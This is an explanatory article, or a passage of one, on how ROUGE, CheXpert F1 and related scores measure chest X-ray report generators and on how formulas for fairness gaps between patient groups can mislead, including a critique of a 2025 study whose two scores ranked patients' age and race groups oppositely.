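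If the model leaves out "The" and writes "Heart is slightly enlarged", the labeler finds no mention of the heart and F1 falls to 0. ROUGE-1 rises a little because "the" was not in the reference. The table shows CheXpert F1 for these reports and for the other variations from the previous section, assuming the labeler works as described.

| Generated report | ROUGE-1 | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. No cardiomegaly. | 0.89 | 0 |
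| B: The heart is slightly enlarged. No effusion or pneumothorax. | 0.56 | 1 |
| B without "The": Heart is slightly enlarged. No effusion or pneumothorax. | 0.59 | 0 |
| C: There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. Severe cardiomegaly. | 0.89 | 1 |
| D: There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. Mild cardiomegaly. The bones are intact. The mediastinum is normal. | 0.69 | 1 |
| E: Mild cardiomegaly. | 0.36 | 1 |

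Smit and colleagues found that the CheXpert labeler left Cardiomegaly blank for a radiologist's report in MIMIC-CXR that said "Heart is mildly enlarged". If that report is the reference, a model that correctly writes "cardiomegaly" gets a false positive.

Other phrase lists have similar gaps. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) uses two keyword lists of its own for an enlarged heart. Only one includes "heart is mildly enlarged", and neither includes "heart is slightly enlarged".

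Smit and colleagues describe other errors. The labeler missed cardiomegaly when it was misspelled "cariomegaly". It marked a fracture as present in a report that found "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", and pneumonia as present in one that described it as "completely resolved". The word "stable" is also ambiguous, because both a normal heart and an enlarged one can be stable. Irvin and colleagues' labeler treats "heart size is stable" as uncertain, whereas *ORGAN* (2023), a paper on a report generator, lists "cardiomediastinal contours are stable" among the phrases for a positive Enlarged Cardiomediastinum label.

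The labeler's errors affect the score less when the generated report uses the same phrase as the reference, because it mislabels both in the same way and the labels still match. A model that copies the radiologists' usual phrases therefore has an advantage, even though the score is supposed to ignore wording.

### Errors that the 14 labels cannot register

Even a perfect labeler would miss some serious errors, because the labels leave out details such as which side a finding is on. If the radiologist reports a small left pleural effusion and the model reports a small right one, both reports are labeled positive for Pleural Effusion, so F1 is 1. A doctor who relied on the generated report could look for the fluid on the wrong side.

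The labels also don't record severity. Report C in the table describes a mildly enlarged heart as severely enlarged and still scores 1. A large pneumothorax gets the same label as a tiny one, although the large one may need a chest tube and the tiny one often heals without treatment.

The CheXpert list has no label for many findings, including chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. PadChest, a Spanish dataset, does label COPD, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues counted it in 12.9% of that dataset's front-view X-rays. If a radiologist describes signs of COPD and a pleural effusion, a model that mentions only the effusion still has an F1 of 1.

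All positive labels also count equally within a report. If the reference lists a pneumothorax and an old rib fracture, leaving out either one gives an F1 of 0.67, but only a missed pneumothorax could put the patient in immediate danger.

### Other scores for clinical content

CheXbert replaces the hand-written rules with a neural network but keeps the same 14 labels. Smit and colleagues first trained it to imitate the rule-based labeler on Stanford reports. They then trained it on about 1,000 reports that radiologists had labeled, and on copies of those reports that a program had translated into German and back. The translation varied the wording, for example by turning "rib fracture" into "broken ribs".

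CheXbert recognises "Heart is mildly enlarged". On the 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, its average F1 was 0.798, close to the radiologist's 0.805. Its F1 was much lower for some labels, such as Pleural Other (0.534) and Lung Lesion (0.664). It may also perform worse on other reports. An additional labeler was built for the DeepSeek-powered system because CheXbert's performance varied on that system's data. A score based on CheXbert still ignores which side a finding is on and how severe it is.

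RadGraph-F1 captures more detail than a CheXpert score. A model called RadGraph identifies the clinical entities in each report, such as body parts and observations, and the relations between them, such as where an effusion is. Researchers calculate one F1 score for matching entities and another for matching relations, then average the two, as *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains. Entities match only if their text is the same. The score can therefore fall because of an error, such as "right" for "left", or a synonym, such as "enlarged heart" for "cardiomegaly".

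RadGraph-F1 scores tend to be low. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* gives a typical range of about 0.15 to 0.49 for chest X-ray systems. According to that paper, even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1, because RadGraph makes errors when it extracts entities and relations. This applies to reports worded differently from the reference, since an exact copy would produce the same errors and score 1.

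GREEN is based on a language model's counts of matched findings and errors. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, define the score as:

> GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

GREEN is 0 if no findings match. Its language model sorts errors into six types: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier examination that the reference does not make, and a missing comparison. Suppose the reference describes an enlarged heart and a left pleural effusion, and the generated report puts the effusion on the right. With one matched finding and one significant error, GREEN would be 0.5, while CheXpert F1 would be 1. The GREEN score depends on which findings the model matches and which errors it classifies as significant. Ostmeier and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 pairs of reports in which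 GPT-4 had identified the errors.

RadCliQ combines several scores into one number, using weights its developers chose to approximate radiologists' assessments. Published descriptions of its components differ. *Faithful AI in Medicine* describes it as a weighted sum of BLEU and RadGraph-F1, while Ostmeier and colleagues also include ROUGE and a comparison of the numerical representations that CheXbert produces for the two reports. They consider RadCliQ hard to interpret because a developer cannot tell from a single number whether a model invents findings, misses them or puts them on the wrong side of the body.

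## How a fairness gap between patient groups is calculated

Researchers score every generated report, then combine the thousands of scores into one number for the gap between patient groups. They use several formulas, and the choice of formula can change the size of the gap and which of two models appears fairer, even when the reports and the scoring metric are the same.

### Signed gaps and largest gaps

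The simplest formula subtracts one group's average score from another's:

> Signed gap = average score of group A − average score of group B

Suppose reports for Black patients average 0.32 on ROUGE-L and reports for White patients average 0.30. The signed gap, Black minus White, is +0.02. If the CheXpert F1 averages are 0.40 for Black patients and 0.43 for White patients, that gap is −0.03. The signs differ because the reports for Black patients score higher on ROUGE-L but lower on CheXpert F1.

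With three or more groups there is no single pair to subtract. Researchers then often use the distance between the best and the worst group, as Bhosale and colleagues do:

> Largest gap = highest group average − lowest group average

In the example, the gap is 0.02 for ROUGE-L and 0.03 for CheXpert F1. Both numbers are positive, so a reader who saw only these would conclude that the two scores agree. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for image classifiers, but also lists which group scored highest and which scored lowest.

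The largest gap depends only on the highest and lowest group averages. If four groups average 0.40 and one averages 0.30, the gap is 0.10. It is also 0.10 if one group averages 0.40 and the other four average 0.30, even though four groups get the worse reports instead of one.

### Why more and smaller groups give larger gaps

A group's average score depends partly on which patients happen to be in the test set. Even if a model is equally good for everyone, some groups will have slightly easier X-rays than others by chance. The largest gap is then the difference between the two groups whose averages happen to be furthest apart. This gap tends to be larger when there are more groups, because an extreme average is more likely, and when groups are small, because their averages vary more.

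The table shows the average gap that chance would produce if there were no real difference between the groups, assuming individual patients' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Patients per group | 2 groups | 5 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| 25 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

A signed gap between two groups chosen in advance does not have this problem. Chance makes it positive as often as negative, so the errors cancel out on average.

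Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the largest gap and several similar measures are too high on average. For one measure, the variance between group averages, they could calculate the excess exactly:

> Expected variance = true variance + average of the squared standard errors

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a group's average. Researchers can estimate the second term and subtract it. On a standard dataset for predicting people's income, differences between groups were statistically significant under the usual measures but not under the corrected one.

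Bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty, draws patients at random from the test set many times and recalculates the gap each time. Each draw adds its own sampling noise, which adds to the excess in the measured gap, so Lum and colleagues correct for noise twice.

Small patient groups can widen the race gap on MIMIC-CXR by chance. Bhosale and colleagues describe test data with 1,381 reports from White patients, 77 from Asian patients and 51 from Hispanic patients. For LLaVA-Rad, a radiology report generator, the largest gap in GREEN score was 2.29 percentage points between the sexes and 8.02 points among five race groups. If individual GREEN scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible but not a figure from the paper, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1 point between the sexes and about 7 points among race groups of these sizes. Much of the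 race gap could therefore be noise. The team warns that its gaps vary a lot, partly because some groups are small, and advises reading them with confidence intervals.

Leaving out small groups makes the result more stable, but then nobody learns how well the model works for those patients. For example, *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) did not compare race groups in one dataset of eye images because the dataset had too few Black patients.

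Repeated images of the same patient can also make a gap look more certain than it is. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this by shuffling the race labels among patients, so that any difference between groups was due to chance. A statistical test that treated every image as independent still found a difference in false alarms 52% of the time, instead of the expected rate of about 5%. A test that resampled whole patients was close to the expected rate. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by randomly choosing one X-ray and report for each patient who had several.

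### Two definitions of the Metric-aware Fairness Difference

Chen and colleagues call their gap the Metric-aware Fairness Difference (MFD) and calculate it separately for each score. They adapted it from a measure that Lin and colleagues used for image classifiers, which subtracts the lowest group's result from the highest group's. When they introduce MFD, Chen and colleagues define it in the same way. In their methods section, however, they give a different formula:

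> MFD = (1/n) × Σ |score of group 1 (i) − score of group 2 (i)|

Here n is the number of "instances", and i indexes them. The two definitions can give very different results if an instance is a patient. Suppose each group has two patients, with scores of 0.2 and 0.6. Both groups average 0.4, so the largest gap is 0. But if the formula pairs the 0.2 in each group with the 0.6 in the other, both differences are 0.4, and so is MFD. Reversing the order of one group's patients would reduce MFD to 0.

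MFD calculated this way would mostly measure how much scores vary from patient to patient. A training method that made all the scores more alike could lower it without bringing the group averages closer together.

A comparison by Bhosale and colleagues suggests how large the effect can be with real reports. They matched each patient with a similar patient from another group who had the same CheXpert labels, and calculated the gap across these pairs. For LLaVA-Rad, the GREEN gap between the sexes was 21.60 points across matched pairs, but 2.29 points between the group averages. They do not give the formula for the matched pairs, but averaging absolute differences would explain such a large gap.

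Chen and colleagues' instances are more likely to be repeated training runs. The groups in their test set differ in size, so there is no natural way to pair the patients. They also repeated every experiment at least five times, following Lin and colleagues. They compared the MFD of two models with a statistical test, which requires several MFD values for each model. If i counts runs, each term is the difference between two group averages, and the formula matches the definition in words.

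The caption for these comparisons includes a symbol for p < 0.001, which doesn't quite fit with five runs per model. With that few runs, the one-sided Mann-Whitney test they used cannot give an exact p-value below 1/252, or about 0.004. If any comparison has that symbol, the team made at least seven runs per model, used an approximate p-value or tested something other than runs. Their code is public, so anyone who wants to reuse MFD can check there how they calculated it.

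Even with several runs, taking the absolute value before averaging can give a gap above zero when the signed gaps average to zero. If the signed gaps in five runs are +0.02, +0.01, 0, −0.01 and −0.02, their average is 0 but MFD is 0.012. This is only a problem for small gaps, because a large gap will usually have the same sign in every run.

### The equity-scaled score and its units

A model can have a small gap because it performs badly for every group, so a developer who looked only at the gap would count some worse models as progress. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) found that methods designed to equalise error rates between groups did so by making the classifier worse for every group.

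Bhosale and colleagues therefore use an equity-scaled score, which combines the average score with the largest gap:

> Equity-scaled score = average score ÷ (1 + largest gap)

If there is no gap, the equity-scaled score equals the average. A larger gap lowers the score by an amount that depends on whether the researcher writes the scores as percentages or fractions. The table shows this for the race gap in GREEN scores for LLaVA-Rad and Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model. The average and the gap are in percent.

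| Model | Average GREEN | Race gap | Equity-scaled score, using percentages | Equity-scaled score, using fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 16.10 | 1.88 | 5.59 | 0.158 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 35.82 | 8.02 | 3.97 | 0.332 |

Qwen2.5 scores higher than LLaVA-Rad if the score is calculated from percentages, which Bhosale and colleagues used. If it is calculated from fractions, LLaVA-Rad's score is twice as high as Qwen2.5's for the same reports.

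This happens because the 1 in the formula stays the same when the units change. In percentages, LLaVA-Rad's average is divided by 1 + 8.02, so the gap lowers its score by 89%. In fractions, the divisor is 1 + 0.0802, and the gap lowers its score by only 7%. With percentages, the equity-scaled score is close to the average divided by the gap (unless the gap is very small), which favors weak models with small gaps. With fractions, it is close to the average, so even a large gap has little effect. Neither choice of units is more correct, and these two models switch order when the top of the scale passes about 32.

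Bhosale and colleagues noticed that some weak models did well on equity-scaled GREEN, which the scaling was supposed to prevent. They attributed this to small gaps between patient groups combined with much worse overall performance.

The same paper may contain both versions. The equity-scaled CheXpert F1 of the team's own model is 69.21 for race, 68.70 for age and 69.38 for sex. If the gaps were in percentage points, each would have to be below half a point, even if the average F1 were a perfect 100. The same model's GREEN gap for race was almost 10 points, so it seems much more likely that the team calculated the CheXpert gaps as fractions and converted the result to a percentage afterwards. If so, readers cannot compare the paper's equity-scaled CheXpert and GREEN scores.

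Bhosale and colleagues point out that the equity-scaled score can also rise when the gap stays the same. With a gap of 4 points, raising the average from 30 to 40 raises the equity-scaled score from 6 to 8. Readers therefore can't tell whether a higher equity-scaled score reflects a smaller gap unless the researchers also report the gap.

### Missed findings and false alarms

Two groups can have the same average score and still receive different kinds of errors. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have an enlarged heart, and a model writes reports for all of them:

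| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged hearts correctly reported | 66 | 90 |
| Enlarged hearts missed | 34 | 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 50 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The gap in F1 is 0, but the model misses an enlarged heart more than three times as often in Group A as in Group B, while patients in Group B are five times as likely to get a false alarm. A missed enlarged heart can delay treatment, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary tests.

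Researchers detect such differences by comparing the groups' sensitivity (also called recall) and false positive rate, which is the share of patients without the finding whose reports wrongly state that they have it. Here, sensitivity is 66% in Group A and 90% in Group B, and the false positive rates are 1.1% and 5.6%. A model satisfies a fairness criterion called equalized odds if both rates are the same for every group.

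Some researchers subtract the false positive rate from sensitivity to get Youden's J. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Glocker and colleagues that compared patient groups this way. In the example, J is 0.65 for Group A and 0.84 for Group B, so the model looks unfair by J even though it looks perfectly fair by F1.

A model can satisfy equalized odds and still have different F1 scores in two groups. Suppose its sensitivity is 80% and its false positive rate is 5% in both groups, but 20% of one group and 4% of the other have the finding. F1 is then 0.80 in the first group and 0.53 in the second. False alarms make up a larger share of the positive reports in the group where the finding is rare, which lowers precision and therefore F1.

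### Equal ranking but unequal error rates

In research on image classifiers, whether there is a gap can depend on which of these measures is used. A classifier gives each X-ray a score for how likely a finding is, and the user chooses a threshold. X-rays that score at or above the threshold count as positive.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a classifier ranks X-rays, without using a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier gives a higher number to a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding than to a randomly chosen X-ray without it. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

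Two groups can have the same AUROC but different error rates. Suppose a classifier gives these numbers to four X-rays from each group:

| | With the finding | Without the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| Group B | 0.7, 1.0 | 0.4, 0.6 |

In each group, the X-rays with the finding get higher numbers than those without it, so AUROC is 1 for both. But every number in Group B is 0.2 higher than the corresponding number in Group A. At a threshold of 0.55, the classifier misses one of the two findings in Group A and raises no false alarms. In Group B, it misses neither finding but raises a false alarm on one of the two X-rays without the finding.

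Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022 with classifiers that predicted CheXpert's No Finding label on MIMIC-CXR. AUROC did not differ significantly between Black and White patients. At a shared threshold, however, the classifiers predicted No Finding for a larger share of Black patients than White patients, both among those who had a finding and among those who did not. Which group was worse off depends on how harmful a missed finding is compared with a false alarm. The reference labels were also unreliable, since the CheXpert labeler had an F1 of only 0.543 for No Finding in an earlier test on MIMIC-CXR reports.

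In 2026, Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether this holds more widely. They built 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each pairing of nine image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) and 13 findings. For each classifier they set one threshold for all patients, intended to detect 80% of X-rays with the finding. They then compared White, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients in MIMIC-CXR. They found no significant race gap in AUROC for any classifier, but a significant gap in the false positive rate for 107 of them. The median gap was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and chance would explain about 4 of those. In the CheXpert dataset, which comes from a different hospital, the false positive gap was significant for 54 classifiers, and again none had a significant gap in AUROC.

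The classifiers may still have ranked X-rays better for some groups than for others. The median AUROC gap in MIMIC-CXR was 0.060, but a gap typically had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant, so the test could have missed real differences. Gaps in sensitivity were not significant in either hospital.

In MIMIC-CXR, the group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity for 60 of the 117 classifiers, about twice as many as expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, but the median sensitivity was 50% for Hispanic patients and 70% for White patients. Whether the classifiers appear to work better for Hispanic or White patients therefore depends on whether a study reports only false alarms or only missed findings.

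### A generated report also has a threshold

A generated report doesn't give a probability for each finding. It either mentions an enlarged heart or it doesn't, although a phrase such as "possible edema" expresses some uncertainty. The model's training and decoding settings in effect set a threshold for how strong the signs in the image must be before it mentions a finding. The hospital did not choose this threshold and usually cannot adjust it.

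Researchers who have only the finished text cannot calculate an ordinary AUROC, because they have no scores to rank the patients by. They can calculate CheXpert F1 for each group, but a gap in F1 could have at least two causes. The model may be worse at recognising disease in one group's X-rays, or it may recognise disease equally well in both groups but mention it more readily in one.

Comparing sensitivity and the false positive rate can help separate these explanations. If both are higher for one group, the model may simply have a lower threshold for mentioning findings in that group. If sensitivity is higher but the false positive rate is lower, a difference in threshold cannot fully explain the gap, and either the model recognises findings better in that group or the group's X-rays are easier to read. CheXpert precision cannot replace the false positive rate in this comparison because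 it also depends on how common the finding is.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested classifiers, not report generators, so it is uncertain how much of the gap in generated reports comes from thresholds. If thresholds are the main cause, the gap will be harder to fix in report generators than in classifiers. A hospital can change a classifier's threshold without retraining it, but a report generator has no single setting that controls how readily it mentions an enlarged heart.

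## The study in which ROUGE and CheXpert ranked patient groups oppositely

Chen and colleagues published their study in *Nature Computational Science* in April 2025. They wanted to reduce the gaps between patient groups with a new training method, and first measured the gaps in models trained in the usual way. ROUGE and CheXpert scores already disagreed about age and race in these baseline results.

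### Models, patients and scores

The team generated reports with R2Gen, a model from *Generating Radiology Reports via Memory-driven Transformer* by Chen, Song and colleagues (2020), a separate team led by a different Chen. R2Gen converts an X-ray into numerical features and writes the report one word at a time, keeping the three most promising versions so far. Chest X-ray reports repeat many phrases, such as "The lungs are clear bilaterally", and R2Gen has a small memory that helps it learn and reuse these patterns.

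Chen and colleagues used BART-large for report summarisation. They also tested Llama 2 13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, to see whether a much larger model had gaps too. They trained it with LoRA, which takes less computation because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small number of added ones. Another task, unrelated to X-rays, was summarising research articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature.

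The radiology data came from MIMIC-CXR, with 102,238 cases for training and 1,341 for testing. The team compared two patient groups each for sex, age and race, using six scores: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, and CheXpert precision, recall and F1. Across two radiology tasks, these three comparisons and six scores give 36 score gaps between groups.

### Opposite rankings for age and race

The table shows which group had the higher scores.

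| Patients compared | Higher ROUGE | Higher CheXpert, in most comparisons | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | Women | Yes |
| Under 65 and 65 or over | Under 65 | 65 or over | No |
| Black and White | Black | White | No |

ROUGE favoured the same groups in both radiology tasks. CheXpert followed the pattern in the table in 15 of 18 comparisons. Twelve of the 18 concerned age or race, so CheXpert favoured the opposite group from ROUGE in at least nine of those twelve, even if they included all three exceptions.

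Both scores ranked women and men in the same order, and Chen and colleagues describe the gap between them as large. A developer who checked only sex would have had no reason to suspect that the choice of score mattered. For race, the developer could have reported that the model was worse for White patients or for Black patients, depending on the score.

The 15 matching results are weaker evidence than 15 separate experiments would be, because the metrics are related and both tasks use patients from the same hospital. If precision and recall are both higher for White patients, for example, F1 usually is too. Even if the direction of each gap were a coin toss, the two tasks would agree on all three patient comparisons one time in eight. The size of the gaps and the number of patients therefore matter more than how often the directions matched.

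### Results that could not show a reversal

Chen and colleagues scored the PubMed summaries only with ROUGE, so those results could not show a reversal between two kinds of score. The CheXpert labeler would find nothing to compare in most summaries of drug trials or mouse studies, for example. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L could have given conflicting results, but all three measure shared wording.

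The groups also differed. One PubMed comparison was between species, so its groups were made up of articles rather than patients. A gap between them means that the model's summaries share more words with the original abstracts for some kinds of article than for others. To test for a reversal, researchers would need a second score that checks whether the summary and the abstract report the same main result, such as a treatment reducing deaths.

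The evidence from Llama 2 is also limited. Chen and colleagues found significant gaps between groups for this model, which supports their claim that larger models can also be unfair. But they compare its overall performance before and after their new training method using three text-generation scores, a category in which they include ROUGE. The clearest evidence that ROUGE and CheXpert can rank patient groups oppositely therefore comes from R2Gen and BART.

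### Patients in two groups at once

A model may work reasonably well for men on average and for Black patients on average, but badly for Black men. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared groups defined by two characteristics, such as sex and race, and again found significant differences. The largest gaps they highlight are between groups defined by sex and either race or age. The comparisons by race and age are in the supplement.

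The results for single characteristics suggest the following pattern of highest and lowest scores, assuming the effects of sex, age and race simply add up.

| Groups defined by | Highest and lowest ROUGE | Highest and lowest CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and race | Black women, White men | White women, Black men |
| Sex and age | Younger women, older men | Older women, younger men |
| Race and age | Younger Black patients, older White patients | Older White patients, younger Black patients |

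By this reasoning, a researcher using CheXpert would worry most about Black men, and one using ROUGE would worry most about White men. The conflict would be greatest for race and age because the scores disagree about both, and the group with the best reports by ROUGE would have the worst by CheXpert.

Even real differences by sex and by age do not always predict how a model will perform on a group defined by both. Lin and colleagues trained image classifiers to detect any abnormality in MIMIC-CXR X-rays, and measured how well the classifiers ranked abnormal X-rays above normal ones. The ranking was worse for men than for women, and worse for patients aged 60 or over than for younger ones. When the team combined sex and age, they singled out women under 60 as having a lower score, although the separate results would have suggested older men.

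Lin and colleagues also found larger gaps for combined groups than for single characteristics in all four of their datasets. Chance explains part of that increase, because combining characteristics creates more and smaller groups. In Chen and colleagues' study, combining sex and race gives four groups, which form six pairs. The three combinations in the table give 18 pairs, or 216 possible comparisons across six scores and two tasks. If no real differences existed, about 11 comparisons would still be significant at the usual 5% level. The largest of so many gaps will usually look bigger than it really is, so it needs to be confirmed in other patients.

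### What repeating the experiments can show

Chen and colleagues ran each experiment at least five times. They used a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether one group's values tend to rank higher. If each value comes from a separate training run, as seems likely, a very small gap can be statistically significant.

For example, suppose ROUGE-L for Black patients is between 0.283 and 0.287 in five runs, and for White patients between 0.278 and 0.282. Every result for Black patients is higher, so the two-sided p-value is 0.008, although the averages differ by only about 0.005. If the model were trained again from a different random starting point, the gap would probably be in the same direction. But every run uses the same test patients, so if the Black patients in this test set happen to have X-rays that are easy to describe, their scores will be higher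 every time.

A reversal also requires both gaps to be real. If the ROUGE gap is clear but the CheXpert gap could easily be due to chance, the evidence would also fit a model that favours Black patients by ROUGE and treats the groups equally by CheXpert. The scores would still disagree, but less than if they ranked the groups oppositely.

With 36 gaps to test, one or two would be significant at the 5% level even if there were no real differences. These false positives alone could not produce the consistent pattern the team found, but they are a bigger problem for anyone who picks out a single gap, such as the one in CheXpert recall between Black and White patients on one task.

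### Few Black patients in the test set

Black patients account for 19.1% of Chen and colleagues' records. If the 1,341 test cases have a similar racial makeup, about 256 are from Black patients and 850 from White patients. The number of distinct patients is probably much smaller.

Chen and colleagues cannot have applied their rule of keeping one X-ray per patient across their whole dataset, because they trained on 102,238 cases and MIMIC-CXR has only 65,379 patients. Many patients must appear more than once, perhaps once for each hospital visit.

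The test set probably has repeat patients too. MIMIC-CXR has an official training and test split, which the original R2Gen paper used, and its test set has 5,159 images from only 293 patients. Chen and colleagues do not name their split, but it was probably this one. They had 76 training cases for every test case, close to the official split's 72 training images per test image. Holding out a more typical 10% or 20% of the data would have given them a far larger test set.

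*Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) reports the number of White, Black and Asian patients in the part of the official test set it used. There were 205 White patients with 2,235 X-rays and 45 Black patients with 676. Black patients had an average of 15 X-rays each, so a few patients with many X-rays could strongly affect the group's average.

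The table shows how large the score gap between Black and White patients would have to be to be significant at the 5% level in a test of differences between patients. The calculation uses assumed standard deviations for individual report scores of 0.1 for ROUGE-L and 0.35 for CheXpert F1. These values are plausible but not taken from the study.

| Assumption about the test set | Gap needed in ROUGE-L | Gap needed in CheXpert F1 |
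|---|---|---|
| 256 Black and 850 White patients with one case each | 0.014 | 0.049 |
| 45 Black and 205 White patients, whose repeat X-rays add no new information | 0.032 | 0.113 |

If the team used the official split, the true values are somewhere between the two rows, because a patient's second X-ray adds some information but less than a new patient would. Even the smaller values are large for this field. In the original R2Gen paper, adding the new memory component to a basic version of the model raised ROUGE-L by 0.012 and CheXpert F1 by 0.048. A race gap would have to be at least as large as these gains before anyone could be confident it would also appear in other patients.

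The comparison of women and men is more reliable because both groups are much larger than the group of Black patients. Weber and colleagues counted 141 men and 116 women.

### The mismatch in the age counts

The preprint's patient table lists the younger group's 46,336 cases as 55% of the total, but they are 45%. Either the counts or the percentages for the two age groups are swapped.

Other descriptions of MIMIC-CXR suggest that the percentages are right and the counts are wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that 52.9% of the images come from patients aged 60 or over. The share aged 65 or over must be smaller, but it would be 54.7% if the counts were right. Fan and colleagues, who counted patients instead of images, found that 47.6% were 60 or over. These comparisons are not conclusive, because Chen and colleagues selected their cases differently.

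If someone only typed the counts into the wrong rows, the results are unaffected. If the two age groups were also swapped in the data, every age result would be reversed, and ROUGE would favour older patients. The two scores would disagree about age in either case, because both used the same groups.

There is some reason to think the analysis labeled the groups correctly. Younger patients have more normal X-rays, and a model that relies on stock phrases for normal findings tends to get higher ROUGE scores on those X-rays, so its higher scores for the younger group are expected. Anyone could check the labels directly using the team's public code.

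### One hospital and older models

All the X-rays came from one hospital in Boston, and a report generator can perform very differently elsewhere. Fan and colleagues trained a model on MIMIC-CXR and then tested it on other data without further training. Its F1 for clinical findings was 0.483 on MIMIC-CXR, 0.202 on IU X-ray (from Indiana), and 0.071 on 22 examinations from a local cohort. The last figure is very uncertain because the sample is small. If overall performance can fall by more than half between datasets, the gaps between patient groups may well change too.

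Researchers can't test whether the reversal occurs in IU X-ray, one of the most common datasets in the field, because it has no public information on patients' age, sex or race.

R2Gen is also a weak model by current standards. In its original paper, it had a CheXpert recall of 0.273, so it missed most of the findings in the radiologists' reports. When a model misses this much, a gap between groups may depend mainly on which patients have the few findings it reports often.

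ROUGE can also miss large differences in how well models report clinical findings. R2Gen and Fan and colleagues' 2026 model have nearly the same ROUGE-L, at 0.277 and 0.276, but their F1 scores for clinical findings are 0.276 and 0.483. Part of this difference could come from the labelers, because R2Gen's score used the original CheXpert labeler and the newer model's used CheXbert. The reversal in R2Gen's results may or may not be smaller in a model that detects more findings, and we can't tell from a 2020 model.

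### Whether any group received worse care from the models

Chen and colleagues conclude that medical text generation is unfair across races, sexes and age groups, and that this holds for different model sizes and scores. Their results support this if "unfair" means that average scores differ between groups. In the preprint, they call the groups that their method is meant to help "underperformed", but in the journal abstract they go further and call them "underserved". For age and race, which group is underserved depends on the score used.

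Neither score measures harm to patients. Finding out whether Black patients were at greater risk would require knowing how often the model missed dangerous conditions in each group, and the test set is too small for that. According to Zhang and colleagues, 1.8% of images from Black patients in MIMIC-CXR have a label for pneumothorax, compared with 4.0% for White patients. If the test set were similar, it would have about five cases among Black patients and 34 among White patients. One more miss would then raise the miss rate for Black patients by about 20 percentage points.

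A study by Lin and colleagues on the same dataset supports the CheXpert ranking for race but not for age. Its classifiers were worse at separating abnormal from normal X-rays for Black patients than for others, and worse for patients aged 60 or over than for younger ones, whereas CheXpert scores were mostly higher for older patients. CheXpert scores use F1, a different measure from the one in Lin and colleagues' study, and F1 tends to be higher in groups where findings are common. In that study, 76% of the images from patients aged 60 or over showed an abnormality, compared with 60% for younger patients. Older patients could therefore have higher CheXpert scores even if the model were no better at recognising disease in their X-rays.

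The patient groups also differ in how often their X-rays are normal. Zhang and colleagues report that 44.3% of images from Black patients are labeled No Finding, compared with 34.6% for White patients. The rate is 42.6% for women and 37.1% for men, and it falls from 63.4% for patients aged 18 to 40 to 22.9% for those over 80. The three groups with higher ROUGE scores also have a larger share of normal X-rays, so at least part of each ROUGE gap could come from differences between the patients' X-rays rather than from the model treating similar patients differently.

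## How the same reports can produce opposite rankings

Two patient groups can differ in case mix, meaning how many of their reports are normal, which findings the reports contain and how long they are. ROUGE tends to be higher for X-rays with few findings, while CheXpert F1 can be higher for X-rays with many. A group with more normal X-rays can therefore score higher than the other group on ROUGE and lower on CheXpert F1, even if the model treats every patient alike.

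### A reversal without unequal treatment

Suppose a model's reports get these average scores, whichever group the patient belongs to:

| Reference report | ROUGE | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Few findings | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Many findings | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In Group A, 70% of the reference reports have few findings. In Group B, 40% do. The group averages are then:

| Score | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B) |
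|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.355 | 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.310 | +0.045 |
| CheXpert F1 | 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.360 | 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.420 | −0.060 |

Group A scores higher on ROUGE and Group B scores higher on CheXpert, even though no patient's report would be better or worse if that patient belonged to the other group.

When there are only two kinds of report and the model treats both groups alike, the gap is a simple product:

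> Gap = (share with few findings in A − share in B) × (score with few findings − score with many findings)

The gap in each score is the difference in shares, 0.3, multiplied by +0.15 for ROUGE and by −0.20 for CheXpert F1, so the two gaps have opposite signs. Even a small difference in case mix would produce opposite rankings, but the gaps would also be small. If the shares differed by one percentage point, the gap would be +0.0015 for ROUGE and −0.002 for CheXpert F1.

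There is good evidence that ROUGE favours reports with few findings. *Show, Describe and Conclude* (2020), a paper on a report generator, notes that a model can easily get high overlap scores by generating normal findings. The fixed normal report from Pino and colleagues scored highly in this way. The assumption about CheXpert F1 is less certain, because whether it holds depends on the model and on how researchers calculate the score.

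### Leading on a score while getting worse reports

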